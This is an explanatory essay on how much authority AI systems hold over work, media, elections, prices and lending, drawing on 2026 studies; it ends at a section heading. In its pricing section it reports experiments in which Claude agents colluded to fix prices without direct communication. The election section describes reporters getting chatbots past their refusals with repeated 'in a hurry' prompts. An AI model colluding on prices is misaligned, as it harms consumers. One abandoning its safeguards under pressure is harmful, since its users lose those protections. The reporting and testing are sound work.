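AI might save much more time if people gave it whole tasks instead of working through them with a chatbot. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already do this on a large scale. Elsewhere, far fewer people use agents than chatbots, and most agent users run only one at a time.

### What changes when a person assigns a task

Suppose a baker wants an article about sourdough for her website. In a chat, she asks an AI for ideas, picks one, rejects the first outline and asks for a shorter opening. She can change direction after each reply. If she assigns the whole job to an agent, the agent chooses the angle, structure and examples, and she sees only the finished article. She can still reject it, but she may never learn what the alternatives were.

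In its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic used a classifier to rate how much Claude decided by itself in each conversation, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations, translations and simple questions scored lowest, because the request mostly determines the answer. Apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest.

Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of the 31 kinds of output shown. The average gap was 0.37 points, about the same as moving a little over a third of conversations up by one point. Roughly two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the work within the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had a single prompt.

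Better models explain only part of the gap. Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable models, is used in 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chats, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used the smaller Sonnet model. Differences between users probably contribute to the gap too. Someone who writes blog posts with a coding tool may have learned to write one long, detailed prompt, which can settle many of the choices that a chat user makes one at a time.

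An AI can have high autonomy without a high level of authority. The baker's article might score 4 for autonomy, but if she reads it before publishing, the AI has only made a recommendation, which is the second level. Software that translates weather warnings and sends them out before anyone reads them would score low on autonomy but act at the fifth level. Delegation raises the level of authority only if the result takes effect before anyone looks at it, as may happen when an agent emails customers or buys and sells.

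### Codex inside and outside OpenAI

The most detailed public data on delegation come from OpenAI's Codex, which people now use for other office work as well as coding. Johnston and colleagues compare people with personal accounts, people with company accounts, and OpenAI employees. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. It had passed 5 million by early June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

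The figures below cover periods ending on 11 June. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and generates, and skills are saved instructions that users can reuse for similar tasks.

| | Personal accounts | Company accounts | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Share of output tokens that came from Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
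| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The first two rows differ so much because agents generate a lot of text. On company accounts, the average Codex user generated about ten times as many tokens with Codex as the average user of either product generated with ChatGPT:

(63.3 ÷ 0.173) ÷ 36.7 ≈ 10

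A token is a poor unit of work, though. An agent that rewrites the same file three times generates more tokens than one that gets it right the first time. A few heavy users can also dominate the total. Codex produced 88.3% of the tokens generated by engineers with company accounts, but its share for the average engineer was only 26.8%. Among legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. The share of people using Codex is therefore a better measure of how widely delegation has spread.

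Codex users are assigning larger tasks. The share of users with personal accounts who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share who submitted at least one task of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

These figures measure what people asked for, and one large request in a month is enough for a person to be counted. A language model estimated how long each task would take a person, mainly from the request, so someone who typed "build me a rival to Instagram" would probably be counted even if the agent failed. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects to test whether agents can finish such jobs to a professional standard. The usage figures also cover only people who let OpenAI train models on their data.

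Under 1% of active users with personal accounts used Codex. In a month, 25.6% of those Codex users assigned it a task of more than eight hours, which is fewer than 0.3% of all active users with personal accounts. Delegation of tasks this long is growing very fast from a very low base.

OpenAI reports that the number of non-developers using Codex on company accounts grew 189-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. But people using Codex for office work other than programming, whom OpenAI calls knowledge workers, made up only about a fifth of all Codex users in June.

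Surveys of managers can make agents look more common than this. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of more than 500 technical leaders said in late 2025 that their organisations used agents for more than single-step automation. As in McKinsey's survey, a large company counts even if it makes only limited use of agents, and people with technical jobs tend to work where agents are most useful.

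### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Anthropic has published a similar study of its own workforce. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The study draws on employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, a staff survey, Slack messages, calendars, interviewers' notes on job candidates and 17 interviews with staff.

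According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, the researchers counted agent hours by adding up the running time of every session an employee had started, including any further agents that the first one launched. They left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They assumed a 40-hour week for employees, so a ratio of six to one means 240 agent hours per employee per week, or six agents running throughout the working week. In the research department, the ratio was 19 to one.

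The ratio doesn't mean agents do six times as much work as people. If five agents each spend an hour failing to fix the same bug, they add five hours to the total. Agents may also take on work that people would otherwise leave undone. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they said this was true of 27% of their work with Claude.

Agent use probably also varies widely between Anthropic employees. At OpenAI, the median employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while those at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day by running several agents at once. If use at Anthropic is anywhere near as uneven, the typical employee there has far fewer than six agent hours for each hour of work.

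#### Did the agents raise output?

By mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were each making about five times as many commits (saved changes to code) as in December 2025. Sales staff were closing more deals, and the legal team was processing more contracts. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, one account manager estimated that Claude had automated about 20% of their routine work, and another employee said the time saved let them hold 30% more client meetings.

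Anthropic also tripled in size in a year during this period, and its sales grew rapidly. To separate the effect of agents from other changes, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Like Humlum and Vestergaard, they compared changes over time instead of levels. Adopters added much more code after they started using agents.

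But nobody assigned engineers to adopt agents at random, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Suppose an engineer joins a new project, starts using agents for it and writes twice as much code. Some of the increase may come from the project, since writing new software is often quicker than repairing old software. The comparison would attribute the whole increase to the agents. Outsiders can't test for this, because Anthropic published only totals and charts.

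The extra code doesn't seem to be worse. Wilmers and colleagues compared agents' code with code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. People were no more likely to delete or undo the agents' code within 90 days. This is a careful comparison, but people undo only the mistakes they notice. It is also weak evidence about the output of finished products, which barely increased at the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

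#### Waiting for a person

Agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for someone to respond, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At that rate, a typical 50-minute session would take about 10 minutes if people always replied at once.

Faster replies would not necessarily be worth the effort. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not consider whether the business benefits from keeping agents busy. A waiting agent costs very little, unlike a waiting employee. The 80% figure is better evidence that people set the pace of the work than that the company is being wasteful.

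A growing share of Anthropic employees' Claude use also goes to managing agents. This "meta-work" includes writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing their work, and building dashboards to track them. It grew from 10% of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% in the infrastructure department.

The 22% comes from a classifier that sorted a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, wrongly describes it as a share of employees' time. An employee might spend 22% of her Claude sessions managing agents and still spend most of her week in meetings. Meetings have grown by 20% for the median employee in a year, partly because the company is larger.

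The junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, which makes sense if the company is short of people who can tell whether an agent's work is right. Hochstein worries that cutting junior jobs could leave the industry with fewer such people later, because senior engineers have to start as juniors.

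### When agents write more than people can read

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents produced. They counted each token as 0.75 words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Non-technical staff would need about half the working week. Hochstein gives the figures for four departments, and the last column below shows how much of the output a person could read in 20 hours a week.

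| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share readable in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | All |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 77% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 47% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 5% |

A week has 168 hours, so Anthropic's engineers long ago passed the limit of what they could read. The estimate of reading time may be too high, since nobody needs to read every line an agent produces on the way to a result, and automated tests can check some code. But it may also be too low, because 250 words a minute is a comfortable speed for reading a novel and far too fast for checking a contract or a program.

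If a department spends half its working week reading its agents' output, doubling that output would fill the whole week, leaving no time to assign tasks, meet anyone or act on what the agents found. Suppose an agent writes 400 email replies a week to a letting agency's tenants, and an employee needs three minutes to check each one, or 20 hours in total. If the agency doubles the number of emails the agent handles, checking the replies would take 40 hours, but the employee still has only 20.

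If 1% of the replies contain a serious mistake, and she catches every mistake in the replies she reads, she has these choices:

| Choice | Replies sent | Replies read first | Serious mistakes sent | Level of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | 400 | 400 | 0 | Third |
| Check a random half | 800 | 400 | 4 | Third for half, fifth for half |
| Accept unread work | 800 | 0 | 8 | Fifth |

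Slowing the agent keeps every reply at the third level, because she approves each one before it goes out. But the agency gives up the extra 400 replies. It could hire a second person to read them, but output per person would still be only 400 replies.

If she checks only half of the replies, the decisions are split between levels. The replies she approves before they are sent stay at the third level, and those she never sees move to the fifth. If she checks her half the next morning, after they are sent, those replies are at the fourth level, and a tenant with a gas leak may already have spent the night in the flat.

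Reading a random half of the replies is a good way to find common mistakes but a poor way to stop rare ones, since each serious mistake has a 50% chance of being in the unread half. The employee could do better by checking every reply about gas, water or eviction and letting the agent confirm rent payments by itself. If seven of the eight serious mistakes are in the group she reads, only one is sent without review, even though the agent still decides half of the replies by itself.

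Automation bias can also lead the agency to accept unread work without choosing to. If the agency requires her to approve all 800 replies in her 20 hours, she has 90 seconds for each instead of three minutes, and she will probably start approving the ones that look routine without reading them.

Software can also do the checking. Anthropic's staff use agents to review other agents' work and to sort their requests by urgency. This can catch many mistakes, and it saves people's attention if they see only the work that fails. But work that passes goes out without a person reading it, so it is at the fifth level. Two agents built on the same model may also miss the same mistakes.

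It's sometimes fine to leave an agent's work unread. Managers don't read every email their staff send, and a good agent can earn some of the same trust through a record of reliable work. But one agent may do the work of many employees. If it misunderstands the rules on gas safety, every tenant who asks may get the same bad advice before anyone notices, whereas a clerk's misunderstanding would affect only the tenants she deals with.

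Companies outside the AI industry have run into similar problems, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an account of Anthropic's interviews with its customers. One chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. At another company, an employee refused to read AI-written emails and told colleagues so. A law firm has junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, so that the juniors learn to judge them. Joint review takes more attention per document, but it may give the firm more capable reviewers in future.

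People may also become too tired to supervise agents before they run out of time to do so. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted from supervising several agents at once. Anthropic puts average use among Claude Code users at 20 hours a week, compared with less than six hours for the average American who uses generative AI at work.

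### Are AI companies ahead or just different?

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a "leading indicator" for the rest of the economy. Johnston and colleagues are more cautious, saying that OpenAI is not representative of the typical organisation today.

The best evidence that other firms will follow OpenAI is its recent history. In the second half of 2025, its staff used agents in much the same way as people with company accounts do now, with engineers using them much more than everyone else. Codex produced almost none of the legal and recruiting teams' tokens in January 2026, about 20% by early April, and about 75% within another month. Engineers elsewhere may have started the same shift, since Codex's share of the average engineer's tokens on company accounts grew fivefold in less than six months.

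But OpenAI was unusually well placed to adopt agents. Its staff could use Codex without limits, they knew the models well, and the company ran training sessions during the months when use grew fastest. At Anthropic, one employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. A hospital, by contrast, has patient records to protect, old software that agents can't easily connect to, and managers who have no AI product to promote.

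Agents are also easier to trust with software than with many other kinds of work, even if they are equally good at both. Programmers can test code before they release it and usually restore the old version if it fails, but a letting agency can't take back a letter that told a tenant to ignore a gas leak.

Both companies sell the agents they study. Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing its study shortly before an expected stock market listing. These commercial interests are a good reason to want the underlying data, though the study does include findings that marketing material would leave out, such as the shortage of attention and the fall in junior hiring.

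So far, other firms don't seem to be catching up with OpenAI in how much their heaviest users run agents. Running time for the heaviest users within OpenAI rose by 88% between early April and June. Over the study's sample period, it rose by about 25% for the heaviest users with company accounts and 50% for those with personal accounts. There is also little sign that agents have affected the wider job market. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who worked on the study of Anthropic's workforce, saw no significant impact of AI on American employment by mid-2026.

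The AI companies are probably a fair guide to how software development will change elsewhere, but not to how soon other work will change. The attention limit should apply much more widely than the six-to-one ratio, because it depends only on how much agents produce and how fast people can check it. Most firms are probably still well below it. An employee whose agents produce two hours of reading a week can check all of it, and no decision has to move up a level. But at OpenAI, the median worker's token output rose at least tenfold in every department between November 2025 and June 2026, and a tenfold rise would turn those two hours into 20.

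## Decisions about what people read, watch and believe

AI agents at Anthropic recently began writing more than people can read. Social media software has been producing more than people can review for years. No employee checks a feed before the viewer sees it, and software also removes many posts without human review. Chatbots have less authority because people can still ignore their answers.

The table places four ways in which software affects what people read, watch and believe on the five levels of authority.

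| | What the software decides | Level for that decision | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Which posts or results appear, and in what order | Fifth | What to open, watch or skip |
| Moderation | Whether a post stays up | Fifth for most cases, lower for cases sent to staff | Unclear cases and complaints |
| Answering | Which facts and sources go into a reply | Fifth | What to believe and do, with the reply as information or advice |
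| Writing | What a text says | Second or third if someone edits or approves it, fifth if nobody does | Whether to publish it, and whether to read it |

### How a feed chooses the next video

A platform with billions of posts can't examine every one each time someone opens the app, so its recommender system works in stages. It first gathers a manageable number of candidates, such as posts from friends and videos that similar people watched. It then predicts how the viewer would respond to each candidate, combines the predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring candidates first. YouTube uses one neural network to find candidates and another to rank them, according to *EmoTrack* (2026).

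Suppose a platform gives a video one point if the viewer finishes it and five if she shares it. The expected score is:

Score = 1 × chance of finishing + 5 × chance of sharing

Suppose a company's video feed gives one point when a viewer finishes a video and five when they share it, and ranks videos by expected points. A baking video with a 60% chance of being finished and a 2% chance of being shared scores 0.70. A video of an argument at a council meeting, with chances of 30% and 10%, scores 0.80 and is shown first. If the company cuts the value of a share to two points, the baking video ranks first, by 0.64 to 0.50. People at the company therefore have a lot of control over feeds in general, but none of them decides what a particular viewer sees at a particular time.

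The predictions depend on both the post and the viewer. Meta runs public posts and short videos through large language models to work out their topic and tone, according to Business Today (2026). It combines the results with records of what each person watches to the end, replays, likes or shares.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching a video affected later recommendations more than liking it or following an account did. An earlier audit found that following mattered most. TikTok may have changed its system in between, so neither result reliably shows how it works now. If watching does have that much influence, people can change their feeds without meaning to, for example by watching a video of a car crash.

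### How much viewing depends on ranking

About 37% of what Americans saw in their Facebook Feed in the second quarter of 2026 came from recommended accounts they had no connection to, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). Another 50% came from friends, groups and pages they had chosen, and the rest came from smaller features and logging discrepancies. These figures leave out advertising and anything people watched outside the Feed.

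The 37% covers only posts whose source the software chose. Someone who follows 400 accounts picked those accounts, but software usually picks which of their posts she sees first. In a ranked feed, software sets the order for nearly every view. Some people switch to a chronological feed, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version that doesn't use profiling, but most people presumably keep the default.

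*EmoTrack* repeats an often-quoted estimate that recommendations account for 70% of YouTube watch time. The estimate comes from a YouTube executive's remark in 2018, so it's a poor guide to 2026. It also leaves out videos people find by searching, although software ranks those too.

None of these figures measures how much ranking changes what people watch, since a football fan would probably have found last night's goals anyway. Changes to the ranking system are better evidence. Meta's *2026* (2026) reports that improvements in the last quarter of 2025 raised time spent on Threads, its text-based social network, by 20%. Meta has an interest in telling investors that its AI works, but it can test a new ranking on some users and compare them with the rest, which outsiders can't do.

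Ordering a feed easily passes the share test. Human review would be close to impossible because almost everyone's feed is different, so Facebook would need something like an editor for every reader. Its 20 most-viewed posts made up only 0.03% of American Feed views in the second quarter.

The result of the dependence test is less clear, because a viewer can close the app and read a newspaper, but a café that finds most of its customers through Facebook has much less choice.

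### Removing posts

The Digital Services Act has made content moderation in the European Union unusually easy to study. It generally requires an online platform that restricts a post to give the user its reasons and submit them to a public database. Each entry records whether software found the post and whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or not automated.

*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million entries from the database's first two months. Software found and decided on most of the content that broke the rules. But the platforms reported very different practices. TikTok made more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, which said it used no automation. Totals across platforms therefore mostly reflect the platforms that report the most decisions. TikTok said in 2025 that automation accounted for over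 85% of its removals for rule violations.

The database also leaves out every decision to do nothing. Suppose software scans a million posts, removes 1,000 and sends 500 doubtful ones to staff, who remove 300. Software made 77% of the removals (1,000 ÷ 1,300). But it also left 998,500 posts up without human review, so it made 99.95% of all the decisions. The 99.95% figure is a better measure of who decides what stays online, but the 77% figure is closer to what the database can show.

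Neither figure indicates much about how important the decisions are, since a decision about a fake advert for sunglasses counts the same as one about a video of a massacre. Some of the software is also barely AI, since it only checks whether a file matches one that staff have already banned.

Users can complain about a removal, and the Act doesn't let platforms settle complaints by software alone. This is a real safeguard, but it doesn't move the original decision down to the fourth level, because a person reviews the decision only if someone objects. If a platform removes a journalist's war footage, she may win her complaint a week later, when few people are still looking for it.

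### Answers in place of links

Search engines have ranked pages for decades, but until recently people read and compared the pages themselves. An AI summary now does some of that work by selecting a few facts from a few sources, and someone who reads only the summary doesn't see what it left out.

Many people who see an AI summary in Google's search results don't click through to a website. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits. Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions, which need fewer clicks anyway, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap.

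Far fewer people use chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey of 48 countries and territories, 7% of people used one for news each week, as did 15% of those under 25. Those shares are probably higher now.

Estimates differ on how many adults use chatbots to search for information in general. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and 42% of those users searched for information with them, which would be about 21% of adults. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* gives the share as about four in ten adults. The figures may differ because one of the two sources applied the percentage to the wrong group.

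Surveys about chatbots also miss people who read an AI summary because it happened to be above the search results.

### Asking for help with a decision

People also ask chatbots for help with their own decisions. In its October 2026 Signals data, OpenAI sorts work-related ChatGPT messages into 165 activities from O\*NET, an American database of occupations. "Making decisions and solving problems" was the most common activity in American work requests in early 2026, at 21.6%. Rijo reports that "thinking creatively" came second, at 15.6%, and that the decision-making category accounted for 19.4% in Germany.

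Advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work requests in a year, while "interacting with computers", which includes programming, fell from 11.7% to 6.7%. That fall explains little of the rise in advice, although a shrinking category automatically increases the share of the others. Among requests that weren't about computers, advice rose from 6.2% (5.5 ÷ 88.3) to 9.6% (9.0 ÷ 93.3).

It's less clear whether workers are seeking advice or preparing it for others. O\*NET has an activity called "Providing Consultation and Advice to Others", which a worker does for clients or colleagues. If OpenAI's category follows that definition, some of the growth comes from consultants and accountants using ChatGPT to prepare advice for other people.

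Even when someone plainly asks ChatGPT for a decision, the request doesn't show who made the decision. Suppose a restaurant owner asks whether to hire a second chef or close on Mondays, and ChatGPT suggests closing. She may have already decided and only want to hear the arguments against her choice. She may check her Monday takings and then agree, or she may close because ChatGPT said so. Her message could be identical in all three cases, and OpenAI would count it the same way in its data.

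Formally, ChatGPT only makes a recommendation, because the restaurant's hours stay the same until she changes them. In the third case, though, she contributes nothing to the decision beyond changing the sign on the door. The 21.6% figure is therefore good evidence that people consult AI about decisions at work, but it doesn't show that AI makes a fifth of those decisions.

### The 2026 midterm elections

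The American elections of November 2026 are a useful test because pollsters asked voters about AI and researchers checked chatbots' answers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. In the poll, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, but only 12% to find out how to vote and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

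In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a poll from March, 37% said they were at least somewhat comfortable with a chatbot helping them choose a candidate. The gap between that and the 10% in September suggests that discomfort isn't the only thing holding people back, and many voters may already know whom they support.

#### Wrong dates and missed deadlines

In October, seven AI products gave wrong or outdated answers to 13.9% of questions about voting logistics. The consultancy Dewey Square Group did the research for a non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, and McQue reported the result for NPR. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline or a required step.

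Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit replied that it had compared the answers with those from the web version and found them similar.

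The poll and the test together give a rough idea of how many people could have been misled. If the 12% of adults who wanted to know how to vote each asked one question, at the average error rate of 5.9%, then 0.7% of all adults would have received a misleading answer. If they each asked three questions and errors were independent, about 2% would have received at least one.

Both estimates are probably too high for chatbots alone, because ChatGPT, which has a very large audience, did better than average on the test, and some people will have checked the answer or never meant to vote. But the test also covered Google's AI summaries, which reach people who wouldn't tell a pollster that they had used AI.

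Chatbots struggle with voting rules partly because the rules vary by state, county and even precinct, and change between elections. They could send people to their state's official election website instead, but the States United Democracy Center found that AI platforms did this in less than half of the nearly 1,000 answers it studied. Most people won't find it easy to catch the errors themselves. Only 20% of adults in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) said it was easy to verify whether information from AI was accurate.

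Other tests found both more and fewer problems. A study by the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if that many students got the answers right with an ordinary search engine. An error rate shows little about the harm chatbots do unless we also know how often people would have been wrong without them.

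#### Choosing a candidate

NPR's reporters also posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent and asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often with a claim to be "in a hurry", every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to consider, but none gave the independent one. Tim Chambers of Dewey Square Group said his team calls such answers "leaky refusals".

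OpenAI said the exercise set out to produce a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said people asked for voting recommendations in about 0.01% of American Claude conversations during one week in late September. The share of people who ask at some point could be much larger, because a voter who has hundreds of conversations a year may ask in just one of them.

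A chatbot's list of candidates is a recommendation, so it belongs at the second level. How much it affects the vote depends on the voter. One man told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he did not have the time or desire to do his usual research, and that he respected the chatbot's "intelligence". He still cast the ballot, but he seems to have let the chatbot do much of the choosing.

Chatbots can also change the minds of voters who engage with them. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports research in which chatbots measurably swayed people's choices. Those results show what can happen when a chatbot argues for a side, but most adults didn't plan to ask one in November.

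Chatbots were a minor source for most voters. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, by caucusai, reports that only 15% of respondents to a Change Research poll in May said they were likely to use one to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles, 62% for conversations with other people, 57% for candidates' websites and 53% for social media. But software ranks almost everything on social media, and many people find news articles through a feed or a search engine. Recommender systems therefore probably had more influence than chatbots over what voters saw, though far fewer people would describe using them as using AI.

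### Who writes the text

By 2025, AI was writing a large share of new web pages, though estimates vary widely with what counts as AI-written. Ahrefs, a search-marketing software company, examined 900,000 new pages from April 2025 and found some AI-written text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. Graphite, a marketing firm, sampled 65,000 articles and counted one as AI-written only if software had produced most of it. About half of the sampled articles published in the months up to May 2025 met that definition.

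Russell and colleagues checked 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 and found that AI had written about 9% at least in part (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). Liang and colleagues estimated a higher share for corporate press releases, up to 24% by late 2024 (*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, 2025).

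| Text | Period | Share | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New web pages (Ahrefs) | April 2025 | 74% | Any AI-written text |
| New web articles (Graphite) | To May 2025 | About half | Mostly AI-written |
| American newspaper articles (Russell and colleagues) | Summer 2025 | 9% | Partly or fully AI-written |
| Corporate press releases (Liang and colleagues) | Late 2024 | Up to 24% | AI-assisted text |

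All four are at least a year old, and the shares may well be higher now.

#### How detectors work, and how often they fail

Most detectors are classifiers that developers train on known human and AI texts to tell the two apart by patterns in wording and structure. Liang and colleagues instead estimated the mix of human and AI writing across a whole collection, without judging single documents. They compared how often words appear in the collection with how often people and AI each use them, then found the mix that fits best.

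Graphite tested its detector and found that it wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones. Those rates make it possible to correct a result:

True share = (flagged share − 4.2%) ÷ (100% − 0.6% − 4.2%)

If the detector flags 50% of articles, the true share is about 48%, so its errors barely change the estimate. If it flags 9%, the true share is only about 5%, because people wrote nearly half of the flagged articles. A low estimate, like the one for newspapers, therefore requires a much more accurate detector. Russell and colleagues used one with a lower reported false-alarm rate.

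The error rates may not hold for other text. Graphite measured how often AI-written articles went undetected by testing articles it had generated itself, and text from a newer model, or text carefully edited by a person, could be harder to detect. People who read a lot of AI-written text may also start to write like it.

Detectors also can't show how much authority AI had over what was published. A detector could flag an article for which AI rewrote a reporter's notes, even if she checked every line and her editor approved it. It could also flag articles from a website that publishes 500 a day without anyone reading them first.

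#### Published is not the same as read

Most web pages have very few readers. Suppose a content farm publishes 1,000 AI-written articles that get two readers each, and a newspaper publishes one article by a journalist that gets 50,000. AI wrote 99.9% of the articles, but those articles got only about 4% of the readers (2,000 ÷ 52,000).

Ranking software may be keeping people from seeing much of what AI writes on the web. Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles in Google's search results, although AI had written about half of new articles. Search results are an imperfect measure of what people read, and they include articles from before the AI boom, but the gap is large.

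A page that hardly anyone reads can still affect what people believe if a chatbot uses it as a source. Bot Mutiny reports that campaigns and political influence operations now write material hoping chatbots will repeat it. In the election test, chatbots generally shifted to less trustworthy sources when answering questions based on attacks by a candidate's opponents.

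## Decisions about money, goods and jobs

Software trades shares, sells advertising space and makes many routine lending decisions without anyone reviewing each one, and most of these systems are older than chatbots. AI agents that can run a shop or negotiate a sale are much newer. They can strike deals that people are happy with, but the shops they run have struggled to make money and still need a lot of human help.

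### Share trading, advertising and prices

When a pension fund sells a million shares, a manager decides to sell, but software usually splits the sale into small orders and picks each order's time and price. Other firms use software to buy and sell within fractions of a second and profit from tiny price differences. The US Congressional Research Service reported in 2016 that this high-frequency trading made up about 55% of US share trading. That figure leaves out the slower software that pension funds use, so software probably placed an even larger share of orders.

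Placing orders therefore passes the share test, though people still make many of the decisions about which companies to own.

At this speed, nobody can catch a mistake before it costs money. In August 2012, faulty software lost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Firms and exchanges rely on limits that people set in advance, such as a maximum order size and an automatic halt if prices fall too far.

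Advertising auctions are almost as fast. While a web page loads, software takes bids for its advertising space. In a common design, the platform multiplies each advertiser's bid for a click by the predicted chance of a click. A bakery that bids $1 with a 3% chance is worth 3 cents, and a gym that bids $2 with a 1% chance is worth 2 cents, so the bakery's advert appears. The baker sets a budget and perhaps a maximum bid, but she never hears about most of the auctions she enters.

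Software also sets prices, and it may learn not to compete. Two petrol stations might each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 5 cents a litre, earning €50 each. If one cuts its price by a cent and wins 400 litres from the other, it earns €56 (1,400 × 4 cents). But if the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, nobody switches and both earn €40. Software that learns from such results may stop cutting prices, even if the two owners have never spoken.

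There is some evidence that this happens. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that where two German petrol stations competed, margins rose only after both seemed to have adopted pricing software.

Newer AI systems may do the same. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion in experiments with groups of Claude agents. A Chinese summary of that research, 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), reports that the agents could fix prices through public signals without communicating directly. Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, so it doesn't deal well with prices that rise without one.

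### How a lender decides one application

Lending shows most clearly how people can set the rule while software decides the case. Suppose a nurse applies online for an £8,000 car loan. The lender's software takes her income from the form and her debts and payment history from a credit bureau. A model then estimates the chance that she will default. Many lenders use logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the applicant and converts the total into a probability. With invented weights, it might look like this:

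z = −3.6 + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past year) + 1.5 × (debt ÷ annual income)

Chance of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The nurse missed one payment, and her debts equal 40% of her income. So z is −2.2 (−3.6 + 0.8 + 0.6), and her chance of default is about 10%. For a real model, software fits the weights to the records of past borrowers, but people choose which facts the model can use.

Someone has to set a threshold before a lender can use a score to approve or reject applicants. If the lender earns £600 when the nurse repays her loan and loses £5,000 when she defaults, it breaks even when the chance of default is 10.7% (600 ÷ 5,600). The model's estimate could be a few percentage points out, so the lender's credit committee sets the software to approve applicants below 8%, reject those above 13% and send everyone else to an underwriter. The nurse is in the middle group, and the underwriter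 approves her loan after finding that the missed payment was a phone bill she had disputed.

If 1,000 people apply that week and 100 are in the middle group, the software decides 900 cases at the fifth level and the underwriters decide the other 100, with the score as advice. But the committee has a lot of power over all 1,000 because it sets the cutoffs. If it expects a recession and lowers the cutoff for rejection to 9%, the software rejects the nurse, and nobody at the lender finds out about the phone bill.

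Upstart, an American lending platform, told investors in 2025 that more than 90% of the loans made through it were fully automated. It mostly handles personal loans, which need less checking than mortgages, so its figure doesn't represent lending as a whole.

### How much authority British financial firms give AI

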